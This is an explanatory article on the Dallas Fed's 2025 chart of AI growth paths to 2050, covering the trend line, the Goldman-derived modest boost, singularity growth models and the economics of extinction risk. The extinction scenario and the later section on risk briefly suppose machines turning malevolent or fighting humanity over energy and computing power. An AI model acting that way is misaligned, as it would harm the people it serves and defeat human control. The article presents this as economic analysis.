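# The Dallas Fed's 2025 chart of AI growth paths: trend growth, benign singularity and human extinction

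## The article, its authors and the 150-year growth trend

The Dallas Fed's AI chart is a line graph of income per person in the United States, with a historical record from 1870 to 2024 and four possible paths to 2050. Artificial intelligence (AI) keeps growth at its old pace on the first path, raises it slightly on the second, brings unlimited abundance on the third, and leads to human extinction on the fourth. The chart comes from *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a short June 2025 article by Mark A. Wynne and Lillian Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The chart later became much better known than the article's text.

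The orange trend line extends the past growth rate of about 1.9% a year. The green modest AI line runs just above it, with AI speeding up productivity growth slightly for ten years. The red and purple lines assume a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and rapid, unpredictable change follows. On the red line, labelled "Singularity: Benign", machines come to produce everything and scarcity ends. This line rises towards $500,000 a head, according to *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On the purple line, labelled "Singularity: Extinction", hostile machines wipe out humanity and the economy falls to zero. The political scientist Sean Richey writes in a hostile essay, *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, that these two lines break away just after 2027.

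Both authors came to the subject from outside AI research. Wynne is a vice president and associate director of research who joined the bank in 1989, according to the Dallas Fed's biography, *Mark A. Wynne*. His fields include business cycles, inflation measurement, the natural rate of interest and monetary unions, and he has advised the bank's president before the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Derr is a research analyst at the bank. She double-majored in mathematics and political science at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, according to the university's profile, *Lillian "Lily" Derr*.

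The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, consists of a board in Washington and twelve regional banks. According to the Dallas Fed's *Headlines* feed, the Dallas bank's job includes "contributing to national monetary policy" and supervising financial institutions. Like the other regional banks, it also employs economists who publish under their own names. Wynne and Derr's article appeared on Dallas Fed Economics, a series of short online pieces that replaced an older bulletin, the Dallas Fed's *Economic Letter*, in 2019. Typical posts from February 2019 in the Dallas Fed archive cover oil producers' spending plans, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and, in a piece by Wynne, how to judge whether a country can repay its debts. The Dallas Fed's entry for the AI article (2025) in the Federal Reserve's research catalogue dates it to 24 June 2025 and files it under "Blog".

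A disclaimer under the article says that the views are the authors' own and should not be attributed to the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. The chart is not an official forecast, and no interest-rate decision is based on it, so it would be wrong to introduce any of its four lines with "the Fed predicts". Federal Reserve economists routinely attach such disclaimers to their research, including a later staff paper from the board in Washington, Carollo, Crane and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026).

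### What the chart measures

The chart tracks gross domestic product (GDP) per capita, which is the inflation-adjusted value of a country's yearly output divided by its population. The World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* defines GDP as the value that all producers in the country add, plus taxes on products, minus subsidies, and population as the midyear count.

Wynne and Derr use changes in this figure to approximate changes in living standards. One person's spending on output is another person's income, so output per head roughly indicates what the average person can afford. The economic historian Richard H. Steckel notes that most economists accept it as a summary of "important aspects of the average availability of goods and services".

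GDP per person is an average, so it doesn't show how income is distributed. GDP also omits unpaid work at home and puts no value on leisure or longer life. The World Bank's definition doesn't deduct for worn-out machinery or depleted natural resources, so a country that must replace its computer chips every few years counts the replacements as output. Steckel adds what economists call the index number problem, which arises because the goods counted in GDP change along with technology, prices and tastes. Comparing 1870 with 2024, for example, means putting a value on antibiotics, which nobody could buy in 1870.

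AI makes this last difficulty worse. Huxiu's commentary gives the example that buying an encyclopaedia once added its considerable price to GDP, while a better answer from a nearly free chatbot adds almost nothing. By that reasoning, the chart could miss some of AI's benefits to people. The omission hardly matters for the red and purple lines, which leave the historical range altogether, but measurement errors could be larger than the small gap between the orange and green lines.

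Productivity is a different quantity, although the article moves freely between the two. It means output per hour worked, and productivity growth is its yearly rise. A simple identity connects them:

GDP per capita = output per hour × hours worked per person

For small changes, the growth rates on the right add up to the growth rate on the left. If productivity grows by 1.9% and hours per person stay the same, GDP per capita grows by 1.9%. If people use some of the gain to work less, GDP per capita grows more slowly. When Wynne and Derr turn a productivity forecast into a GDP per capita forecast for the green line, they are assuming that AI will not much change how many hours the average person works.

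Percentage points measure the difference between two growth rates. An increase from 1.9% to 2.2% a year is 0.3 percentage points, even though 2.2 is about 16% larger than 1.9.

### The trend line

Wynne and Derr report that US GDP per capita grew by about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024. This trend held through two world wars, the Great Depression and the Great Recession, as well as the arrival of electrification, the internal combustion engine and computers, which people at the time thought at least as important as AI seems now. Wynne and Derr name productivity growth as the largest single cause of this growth.

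Other estimates are similar. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Chad Jones puts growth in US income per person at 2.0% a year since the 1880s. Steckel's figure is 1.73% for 1820 to 1998.

Growth has been steady only over the long run. In the World Bank series, US GDP per capita grew by 0.6% in 1961 and by 5.3% in 1966, and it averaged about 3.3% a year from 1960 to 1969. Wynne and Derr describe similar unevenness in productivity, which grew quickly after the Second World War, slowly for two decades from the early 1970s, quickly again from the mid-1990s, and slowly since the financial crisis of 2007–09. The 1.9% figure is an average across all these periods. Extending it to 2050 assumes that growth will not stay as weak as it has been since the crisis, so the orange line is a slightly more optimistic projection than it appears.

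Carried forward, the rate compounds, because each year's growth applies to a total that earlier growth has already enlarged. From 2024 to 2050 is 26 years, so

GDP per capita in 2050 = GDP per capita in 2024 × 1.019^26 ≈ GDP per capita in 2024 × 1.63

If growth stays on its 1.9% annual trend, the average American's income will be 63% higher in 2050 than in 2024. Without compounding, the increase would be only 49%. At this rate, income doubles about every 37 years and grows roughly eighteenfold over 154 years, the length of the historical record.

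The result is sensitive to the growth rate. Income rises 67% by 2050 at Jones's rate of 2.0% and 56% at Steckel's 1.73%. Using a 2.0% trend instead of 1.9% would raise projected income in 2050 by about 2.6%, nearly as much as the entire AI boost on the green line.

Converting the percentages into dollars requires a starting level, which depends on which year's prices the series uses. Wynne and Derr name neither a dataset nor a price base in their text, and they give no dollar figure for any single year. The World Bank's series is in 2010 dollars and Jones's is in 2025 dollars, and the same output is a larger number in 2025 dollars because each dollar buys less. A starting level of $60,000 would grow to about $98,000 by 2050, and one of $85,000 to about $139,000, a 63% rise in both cases. The World Bank's series begins only in 1960 and the US government's annual GDP estimates in 1929, so the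 early decades of any line that starts in 1870 must come from economic historians' reconstructions.

### What it means to extend the line

In Wynne and Derr's account, the orange line includes the effect of AI. They treat AI as the latest in a series of technologies that have kept living standards rising at the historical rate, doing roughly what electricity and computers did before. The personal-finance site Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* misdescribes the line as "trend growth with no AI effect".

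Jones notes that automation has gone on for 150 years without speeding up growth. One explanation is that each great invention arrived in time to stop growth from slowing down. If so, AI may sustain 2% growth for another few decades. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible.

Wynne and Derr offer some evidence for this, citing a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors that documented falling research productivity in many areas. If each new idea takes more effort than the last, keeping the growth rate constant requires either ever more researchers or better tools for them. On this reading, an economy without AI would drop below the orange line. The gap between the orange and green lines would then measure only how much more AI adds than earlier inventions did, and AI's whole contribution would be larger.

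The case against extending the orange line is that people did the inventing throughout the period it summarises. In Jones's other scenario, machines do research themselves and produce better chips, robots and medicines, which would make 150 years of human-paced discovery a poor guide. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue against the boldest forecasts but still regard growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Their figure is for total GDP, so population growth accounts for a small part of it, but growth per person would still be well above the orange line's 1.9%.

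So far the data fit the trend, with no clear departure from it. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, found only small effects of AI on aggregate productivity growth. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. These findings are weak evidence about 2050 because, as Jones points out, electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy.

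### The rest of the article

Most of the article is about ordinary topics such as AI adoption and productivity, rather than the singularity. Wynne and Derr first ask how many firms use AI. Survey estimates vary, partly because the questions and respondents differ, but most fall between 10% and 50%, with a clear upward trend. In many surveys, users are disproportionately male, young and highly educated. The best-documented uses are programming, translation, writing and editing. Most studies find that AI makes workers significantly more productive, and some find larger gains for inexperienced workers, perhaps because experts need less help.

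Wynne and Derr then distinguish a rise in the level of productivity from a rise in its growth rate. If AI makes every worker 3% more productive once, income is 3% higher than it would otherwise have been, both this year and in 2050. If AI instead permanently raises growth from 1.9% to 2.9% a year, income is 29% higher by 2050 and the gap is still widening. Office tools that save time on drafting and coding most naturally produce the first kind of gain. The second requires AI to keep speeding up the discovery of new ideas.

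Wynne and Derr's evidence for faster discovery is thin, and they present it as no more than intriguing. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for an AI model that predicts protein structures. In February 2025 Google released AI co-scientist, a system for generating hypotheses and research proposals. Wynne and Derr also mention press reports of AI in drug discovery, which they call anecdotal. These examples show AI contributing to science, but they don't establish that science as a whole is moving faster, or that the economy is. A year later, on the same blog, the Dallas Fed's *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* (2026) reported a positive relationship between sectors' exposure to AI and their productivity growth. This is better evidence than a Nobel Prize, but a correlation across sectors doesn't show whether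 the gain is a one-time increase or lasting faster growth.

The title, which states that AI "will boost" productivity and living standards, is more confident than the article itself. In the closing paragraph, Wynne and Derr write that AI "could" bring a persistent boost to the level of productivity, "and perhaps even productivity growth", if it accelerates the discovery of ideas. The abstract is even more cautious, stating that AI could add to long-standing gains or "drastically alter the economy in relatively short order". The title also fits poorly with the chart, where the purple line represents human extinction.

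The bank revised the article once, adding three linked references to earlier work, according to a note dated 10 November 2025. The note doesn't identify the references. They may be in passages that mention other research only in general terms, such as the remark that many researchers have noticed how steady growth has been. The four scenarios predate the revision, since the online magazine Aigazine described the 1.9% trend, the modest boost and both singularities in October 2025.

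## The modest AI line: a few thousand dollars by 2050

On the green line, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. Wynne and Derr find this "more reasonable" than either singularity. They estimate it would raise GDP per capita in 2050 by "only a few thousand dollars", which they call "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

Growth on this line runs at 2.2% a year instead of 1.9% for a decade, then goes back to 1.9%. Once the decade is over, the ratio of the green line to the orange one is

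(1.022 / 1.019)^10 ≈ 1.03

Income is about 3% above trend when the boost ends and still 3% above it in 2050, because both lines are growing at the same rate again. If income starts at $60,000, the gap widens from about $2,200 in 2034 to $2,900 in 2050, but only because 3% of a larger income is more money. A boost from 2035 to 2044 would leave income in 2050 just as high, although people would have gone without the extra money in the meantime.

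The light bulb had this kind of effect, according to a paper by Baily, Byrne and two other economists that Fortune (2025) describes. It raised productivity growth while it was spreading, and growth slowed again once the market was saturated, leaving output per hour permanently higher. The economists think generative AI has more in common with technologies that lead to further inventions. Even so, they mainly expect a higher level of productivity, and they warn that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy.

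The assumption that hours worked per person stay the same matters when the gain is this small. If AI led people to cut their working week from 35 hours to 34, almost all of the 3% gain in measured income would disappear, though people would have more free time. Large job losses would have the same effect on income without that benefit. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model a modest scenario in which AI raises annual GDP growth by less than half a percentage point by 2030 and unemployment by only a tenth of a point. If they are right, it is safe to assume constant hours for a boost of the green line's size.

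### Where the 0.3 comes from

Wynne and Derr took the figure from the bank Goldman Sachs. They report that its economists estimated a boost of 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year, with a median of 1.5. The numbers match those in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a report by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4.

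The Goldman economists started from O*NET, a database that breaks more than 900 US occupations into tasks. They judged that generative AI could take on 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and they excluded jobs that are largely outdoor or physical. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of US work, with shares ranging from 46% in office administration to 1% in the cleaning and upkeep of buildings and grounds.

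Hatzius and colleagues then estimated how this exposure would affect productivity. They assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work, which make up about 7% of US employment. Another 63% of workers would keep their jobs and hand part of the work to AI. To estimate productivity gains for workers who keep their jobs, they used five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which generally found 2 to 3 percentage points of extra growth a year. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. Together, these effects add about 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for ten years, starting when roughly half of businesses have adopted the technology.

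That would double the recent growth rate of 1.5%. Hatzius and colleagues point out that productivity growth rose by a similar amount after the electric motor and the personal computer, in both cases about 20 years after the invention. The firm studies are the weakest part of the calculation. Early adopters are probably the firms with the most to gain, and Hatzius and colleagues concede that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate.

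The range comes from changing the assumptions one at a time. The boost falls to 0.3 points if AI can only do tasks no harder than skimming a short article for its main point. In the baseline, AI can work out the interest cost of financing a new building. If it can analyse the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the boost is 2.9 points, which the report rounds up to 3.0 in the range.

Wynne and Derr mistakenly call 1.5 the median of the nine scenarios. It is the baseline, and the median is 1.3. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs 2023) shows the same nine values. Nobody assigned probabilities to them, so the chance that 0.3 is too low is unknown.

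### The range in dollars

The chart's price base is unknown, so the table uses two starting incomes for 2024. In every row, growth is 1.9% a year plus the boost, which begins in 2025.

| Assumption | Boost (points a year) | Years of boost by 2050 | 2050 income above trend | Gain from $60,000 | Gain from $85,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green line | 0.3 | 10 | 3% | $2,900 | $4,100 |
| Goldman, 30-year adoption | 0.5 | 26 | 14% | $13,300 | $18,800 |
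| Goldman, 20-year adoption | 0.7 | 20 | 15% | $14,400 | $20,300 |
| Goldman, baseline | 1.5 | 10 | 16% | $15,400 | $21,800 |
| Goldman, top of range | 3.0 | 10 | 34% | $32,900 | $46,700 |

"A few thousand dollars" is right for the green line from either starting point. Moneywise also puts the gain at about $2,900 a person, or more than $1 trillion a year for the whole country. Under Goldman's baseline, the gain would be about five times as large.

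In the two slow-adoption rows, the annual boost is a half or a third of the baseline's but lasts two or three times as long, so income by 2050 is nearly as high. Wynne and Derr's choice of 0.3 points for ten years therefore represents weak AI in Goldman's framework, rather than capable AI that spreads slowly.

### 0.3 points or 0.2?

The article's text gives the boost as 0.3 percentage points, which would make growth 2.2%, but the chart's label almost certainly reads 2.1%, judging by descriptions of it. Aigazine gives the green line as 2.1% growth for ten years, and Richey calls it a 0.2% uptick for a decade. Moneywise combines the two versions, saying that the scenario lifts growth from 1.9% to 2.1%, "a 0.3 percentage point boost".

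Rounding in the trend figure does not explain the 2.1% label. A trend that rounds to 1.9% is at least 1.85%, and adding 0.3 gives at least 2.15%, which rounds to 2.2%. The label is also not an average over the whole period to 2050, which would be 2.0%. Wynne and Derr could have used an unrounded boost slightly below 0.3, or cut off the second decimal instead of rounding it. The label could also be a mistake.

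With a boost of 0.2 points, income in 2050 would be 2% above trend rather than 3%. The gain would be about $1,900 if income started at $60,000 and $2,700 if it started at $85,000. The difference would be too small to see on a chart whose red line climbs towards $500,000.

### Is the low end the right choice?

Taken literally, the assumption behind Goldman's 0.3 is already false, because AI can do far more than skim an article. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board note that new models complete longer and longer software tasks. As an example of AI speeding up research, they cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

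Wynne and Derr do not make the better argument for a low number, which is that the 1.5 points are a gross figure. In a later article, Goldman Sachs warns that adding them to the existing trend would count some growth twice, because computers and communications technology have driven much of the productivity growth of the past 20 to 30 years. It adds that underlying productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop, so part of AI's contribution would only offset that slowdown. After allowing for both, Goldman's economists expect AI to add 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. The same reasoning applies to the Dallas Fed chart, whose orange trend already includes the gains from electricity and computers. By that reasoning, 0.3 points is close to Goldman's net forecast and not especially pessimistic.

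Some economists project even smaller gains. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. If income rose by the same percentage, the gain in 2050 would be about $700 from a start of $60,000. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Acemoglu separates easy tasks, where success is simple to measure, from hard ones that depend on context, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. He expects AI to do well only at the easy ones and to affect about 5% of output. As AI takes over easy work, people move into jobs where it helps little.

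Estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are nearer to the green line and barely exceed 0.5 points a year. Its economists put more weight on regulation, licensing and legal liability than on the limits of the technology. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia rejects Acemoglu's division and treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps moving up, which leads to explosive growth in some of his scenarios.

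Progress since 2023 has supported Korinek's view of what AI can do more than Acemoglu's. But the size of the boost also depends on how much of that ability firms will use, which is still unclear.

### What the 2026 data show

US productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Syverson (2026) puts the rate at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022 and doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time. The timing better fits the wave of job changes and new businesses that followed the pandemic. But by 2025 AI investment was large enough to stand out in the national figures, so AI could be helping to sustain faster growth that something else started.

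Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view after reviewing data on investment, adoption, prices and jobs. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which is enough to explain why it has had little effect on national productivity so far. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

The best evidence that AI is already having an effect comes from Scott Davis's international comparison, published by the Dallas Fed in July 2026. It starts with the three US sectors whose tasks AI is best able to perform: information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. Productivity in these sectors has grown by 3.7% a year since the start of 2024, compared with 1.7% in the rest of the economy. They account for 16% of hours worked but 40% of the country's productivity gains.

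These sectors might have done well for reasons unrelated to AI, so Davis looks at the same sectors in the European Union, where people use AI less. Use of Anthropic's Claude per working-age person is 3.69 times the world average in the United States and 1.85 times in the EU. In the EU as a whole, Davis finds no link between a sector's exposure to AI and its recent productivity growth. Across individual countries, the link is stronger where people use Claude more.

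We would expect this pattern if AI were raising productivity, but it isn't proof. Claude is only one AI system, and countries that use it heavily may differ in other ways that favour the same sectors, as Davis acknowledges. He also reports that productivity growth outside the three sectors has been falling since 2023. Overall US productivity has grown 2.4% a year since the start of 2024, up from 1.6% in the five years before the pandemic. To match the green line, AI would need to account for well under half of that 0.8-point rise.

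Other researchers find less. At the Kansas City Fed, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, also see faster growth in industries that use more AI, but conclude that AI adoption explains little of the overall shift. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between the two. Goldman did find gains of about 30% in two uses, which Moneywise identifies as coding and customer service.

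Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about 0.5 points to productivity in total since 2019. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is about 0.14 points a year, half the green line's boost. He expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5%, up from 1.5%, as more firms learn to use the technology. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, objects that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from greater efficiency, and that productivity growth has slowed in 2026.

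By November, Furman (2026) was describing the signs of an AI productivity gain as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He also used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The 0.3% is easy to confuse with the green line's 0.3, but Furman's estimates are of the effect of extra spending on the level of GDP. His simulation leaves out productivity, so they are not evidence for or against the green line.

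### The line the chart leaves out

Every line on the chart except extinction shows income growing at least as fast as it did in the past. Moneywise quotes Jim Reid, head of macro research at Deutsche Bank, as saying that AI could also turn out to be "a damp squib", with the investment bubble deflating and productivity barely rising. Reid himself expects AI to make work more efficient, according to Fortune (2026), but thinks measurable productivity gains are probably years away.

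A burst bubble might not do much lasting damage by itself. In Furman's simulation, ending the data centre boom and losing the AI stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. The larger risk is decades of slow growth, because the orange line already includes help from AI. At 1.5% growth a year, an income of $60,000 would reach about $88,000 in 2050 instead of $98,000. That shortfall is more than three times the gain on the green line.

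## The two singularity lines: unlimited growth and extinction

Wynne and Derr give the red and purple lines one short paragraph each. The red line shows a future in which machines improve at a rapidly increasing rate and end scarcity. The purple line shows human extinction after machines turn malevolent. They call the extinction story a recurring theme in science fiction, but add that scientists in the field take it seriously enough to ask for guidelines on AI development.

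The Dallas Fed article labels both lines "hypothetical" and sees "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight. It gives no equation, date or probability for them. On timing, it says only that machines overtake people "at some finite point in the near future" on the purple line. The two curves therefore only illustrate scenarios, and nobody can check them as they can the green line's arithmetic.

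### What the red line would need

No constant growth rate produces a singularity. At a steady 10% a year, about five times the trend, income in 2050 would be 12 times its 2024 level, which is enormous but finite. For income to become infinite by some date, growth has to speed up as the economy gets richer. The simplest way to write this is

g = g0 × (y / y0)^φ

where y is income per person, y0 is its level in 2024, g0 is the growth rate in 2024, and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0, growth never changes and the result is the orange line. If φ is 2, a doubling of income quadruples the growth rate. Solving the equation for income after t years gives

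y = y0 × (1 − φ × g0 × t)^(−1/φ)

The bracket reaches zero, and income becomes infinite, when t = 1 / (φ × g0). With g0 at 1.9% and φ at 2, that happens after about 26 years, in 2050.

This illustration is not Wynne and Derr's model. It uses φ = 2 only because that value puts the explosion in the chart's last year. The explosion would come in about 2077 with φ at 1, and in about 2042 with φ at 3.

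| Year | Income at steady 1.9% (2024 = 1) | Income at steady 10% | Income with feedback, φ = 2 | Annual growth rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.1% |
| 2044 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 7.9% |
| 2049 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 38% |
| 2050 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 158% |

After ten years, growth on the feedback path is still slightly below its 1960s average. After 26 years, income is still lower than it would have been with steady 10% growth, but it becomes infinite about four months later.

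The red line requires feedback that does not appear in the historical record. US income per person has risen about eighteenfold since 1870 while its growth rate has stayed roughly constant, so φ has been close to zero. If φ had been 2 throughout, growth in 1870 would have been about 0.006% a year.

The benign singularity line, as drawn, is less extreme than the unlimited growth it represents. Steady annual growth of about 7% to 8.5%, depending on the starting income, would be enough to reach $500,000 by 2050. Reaching that income might not end scarcity either. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus recalls John Maynard Keynes's 1930 suggestion that an eightfold rise in income might solve "the economic problem". American incomes have since risen most of the way to that level, but Nordhaus sees no sign that people have run out of wants.

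### The case for feedback: machines that do research

New ideas make an economy more productive, and a more productive economy can pay for more research. So far this loop has depended on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines could do all the research, extra output would buy more machines, which would find more ideas and raise output again. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that this can lead to infinite output in finite time. Their core equation is the one above, with the stock of ideas in place of income. They also describe a milder explosion, in which machines make all goods while ideas advance at an ordinary pace. The growth rate then rises without limit, but output is finite at every date.

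Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that infinite income is physically impossible, which rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense. Once machines can do all essential work, they expect growth to follow the stock of computing hardware, which has historically expanded by 20–30% a year. At 20%, income would multiply more than a hundredfold in 26 years. Physical limits would still allow income well above $500,000.

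Whether automating research makes growth explode depends on two parameters, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) call λ and β in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. λ measures how much additional research effort adds to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If machines do the research but people are still needed to produce goods, growth explodes only if λ is larger than β. For the economy as a whole, λ/β is about 1/3, according to the 2020 paper by Bloom and co-authors that Wynne and Derr cite on falling research productivity. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain even constant growth without a growing population.

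The ratio is very different in some industries. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry has not benefited from discoveries elsewhere, and above 1 for software. The case for explosive growth is therefore stronger for AI itself than for the whole economy. Virtual researchers could also provide a large temporary boost. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months.

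Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effect of automating production. Machines that can do all the work of building more machines would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions.

### The case against: bottlenecks

Nordhaus's objection is that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Suppose a research project takes five months of analysis and five months of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project takes five months and the team's output doubles. Making the AI a thousand times better after that adds nothing. Moving the analysts into the laboratory would raise output further, but the laboratory work would still limit it.

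Nordhaus applies the same logic to a whole economy, imagining one that produces only information, which improves quickly, and handicrafts, which barely improve. If people readily accept information in place of handicrafts, spending shifts to information and growth approaches the information sector's pace. If they don't, spending shifts towards handicrafts and growth falls to the handicraft pace. The evidence so far fits the second outcome better. The cost of computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, but economic growth did not accelerate.

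Aghion and colleagues accept that bottlenecks could block the growth explosions in their own models. Growth may depend on "what is essential but hard to improve", such as power plants, because thermodynamics limits their efficiency. They also compare research to fishing. AI may be a better fisherman, but it doesn't change what is in the pond, so good ideas may still run out.

Growth can reach double digits without runaway feedback. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), models a modest scenario that resembles the green line and an extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, including about half of what office workers and professionals did in 2025, and more than doubles productivity on them. GDP is then growing 15.4% a year and is 32% higher than it would have been without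 AI. Nearly one in five workers from office and professional occupations is unemployed.

Nearly all of this growth comes from AI taking over existing work very quickly. The takeover follows S-shaped curves that eventually flatten, so this growth would fade unless another source replaced it. Faster discovery adds very little, because physical tasks still hold research back, and the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher than without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that their model "cannot generate the singularities" in the earlier paper, which Chad Jones also co-wrote. They treat their estimate of AI's effect on research as a lower bound, since the model omits some feedback and rapid progress in robotics. They assign no probabilities to their scenarios, so the 15% is not a forecast.

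Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They concede that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion, but say five things would all have to be true:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on human services or scarce physical goods.
- Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
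- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI makes technology itself advance explosively by automating research.

The last condition is too strong as a requirement for a single year of double-digit growth, since the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches that rate without it. It is more plausible as a requirement for sustaining that pace. Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

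Moll has bet against explosive growth. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, US GDP per capita rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Three other people made similar bets at the same odds. Both sides would break even on average if the chance of explosive growth were 20%.

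Other economists doubt the bottlenecks will last. Jones expects machines to take over the slow tasks eventually, so growth could explode, "but slowly". Trammell and Korinek find natural resources a weak constraint for now, because they account for less than 5% of income and humanity's energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching Earth. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations by the research group Epoch AI in which world output grows by 12% a year once machines do 40% of tasks, even with added frictions such as workers being unable to change jobs.

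Both sides agree that explosive growth is possible in theory, and differ mainly on how long physical and human-centred work will stay slow. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the period up to about 2041, so it doesn't cover the last decade of the chart. The red line is hard to defend if it leaves the trend just after 2027, as Richey reads it, but a late surge before 2050 is much harder to rule out.

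### Dividing by zero people

The purple extinction line plots GDP per capita, which is undefined if nobody is alive and nothing is produced, because it is then zero divided by zero. If machines keep producing while people die, GDP per capita rises. An online commenter objected that the extinction line should therefore climb past the benign line before becoming undefined.

Take an economy of 100 people with an output of $60,000 each, or $6 million in total.

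| People alive | Machines keep total output at $6 million | Each survivor produces $60,000 | Survivors' output divided by the original 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 50 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 | $600,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 | $6,000,000 | $60,000 | $600 |
| 0 | undefined | undefined | $0 |

Only the last column reaches zero. It leaves out machine output and keeps dividing by the population before the catastrophe, so the dead count as people with no income. The ordinary ratio can approach zero too, if the economy collapses faster than the population, but it is undefined once everyone has died. Wynne and Derr don't say which convention they meant.

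GDP per capita measures the average income of the people who are alive, so it can rise during a disaster. This matters for the growth bet, whose terms count only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Taken literally, the terms mean that MacAskill's side would win if 14% of Americans died within a year while output held steady.

### Extinction as a risk to weigh

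Economists who study extinction usually treat it as a probability and ask what people should give up to reduce it. Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, a standard measure based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per capita. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, without placing any value on future generations. Jones notes that this calculation leaves out how well the spending would work.

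Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all humanity would accept in return for AI-driven abundance. They do not assume that the machines are malevolent, as Wynne and Derr do. A conflict over energy or computing power would be enough. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here u is wellbeing, c is consumption and θ (theta) sets how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. At θ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, so wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows. At θ = 2 it becomes 1 − 1/c, which can never exceed 1.

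The result depends heavily on the choice of θ. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, reports figures for 30% annual growth under AI, with future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year. The planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if θ is 1, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance if θ is 2.

The second figure depends heavily on the consumption level at which wellbeing is set to zero. With θ at 2, that level is $1 a year, and wellbeing is 0.99998 out of a maximum of 1 at $47,000, roughly the starting level that the published figures imply. Unlimited consumption could add almost nothing, so almost any risk of extinction is too high. If the zero point were $1,000 a year, the same calculation would put the tolerable risk at about 1%. That is still far below some AI researchers' guesses about the actual risk. Growiec lists about 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 50% for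 Geoffrey Hinton, though also roughly zero for Yann LeCun.

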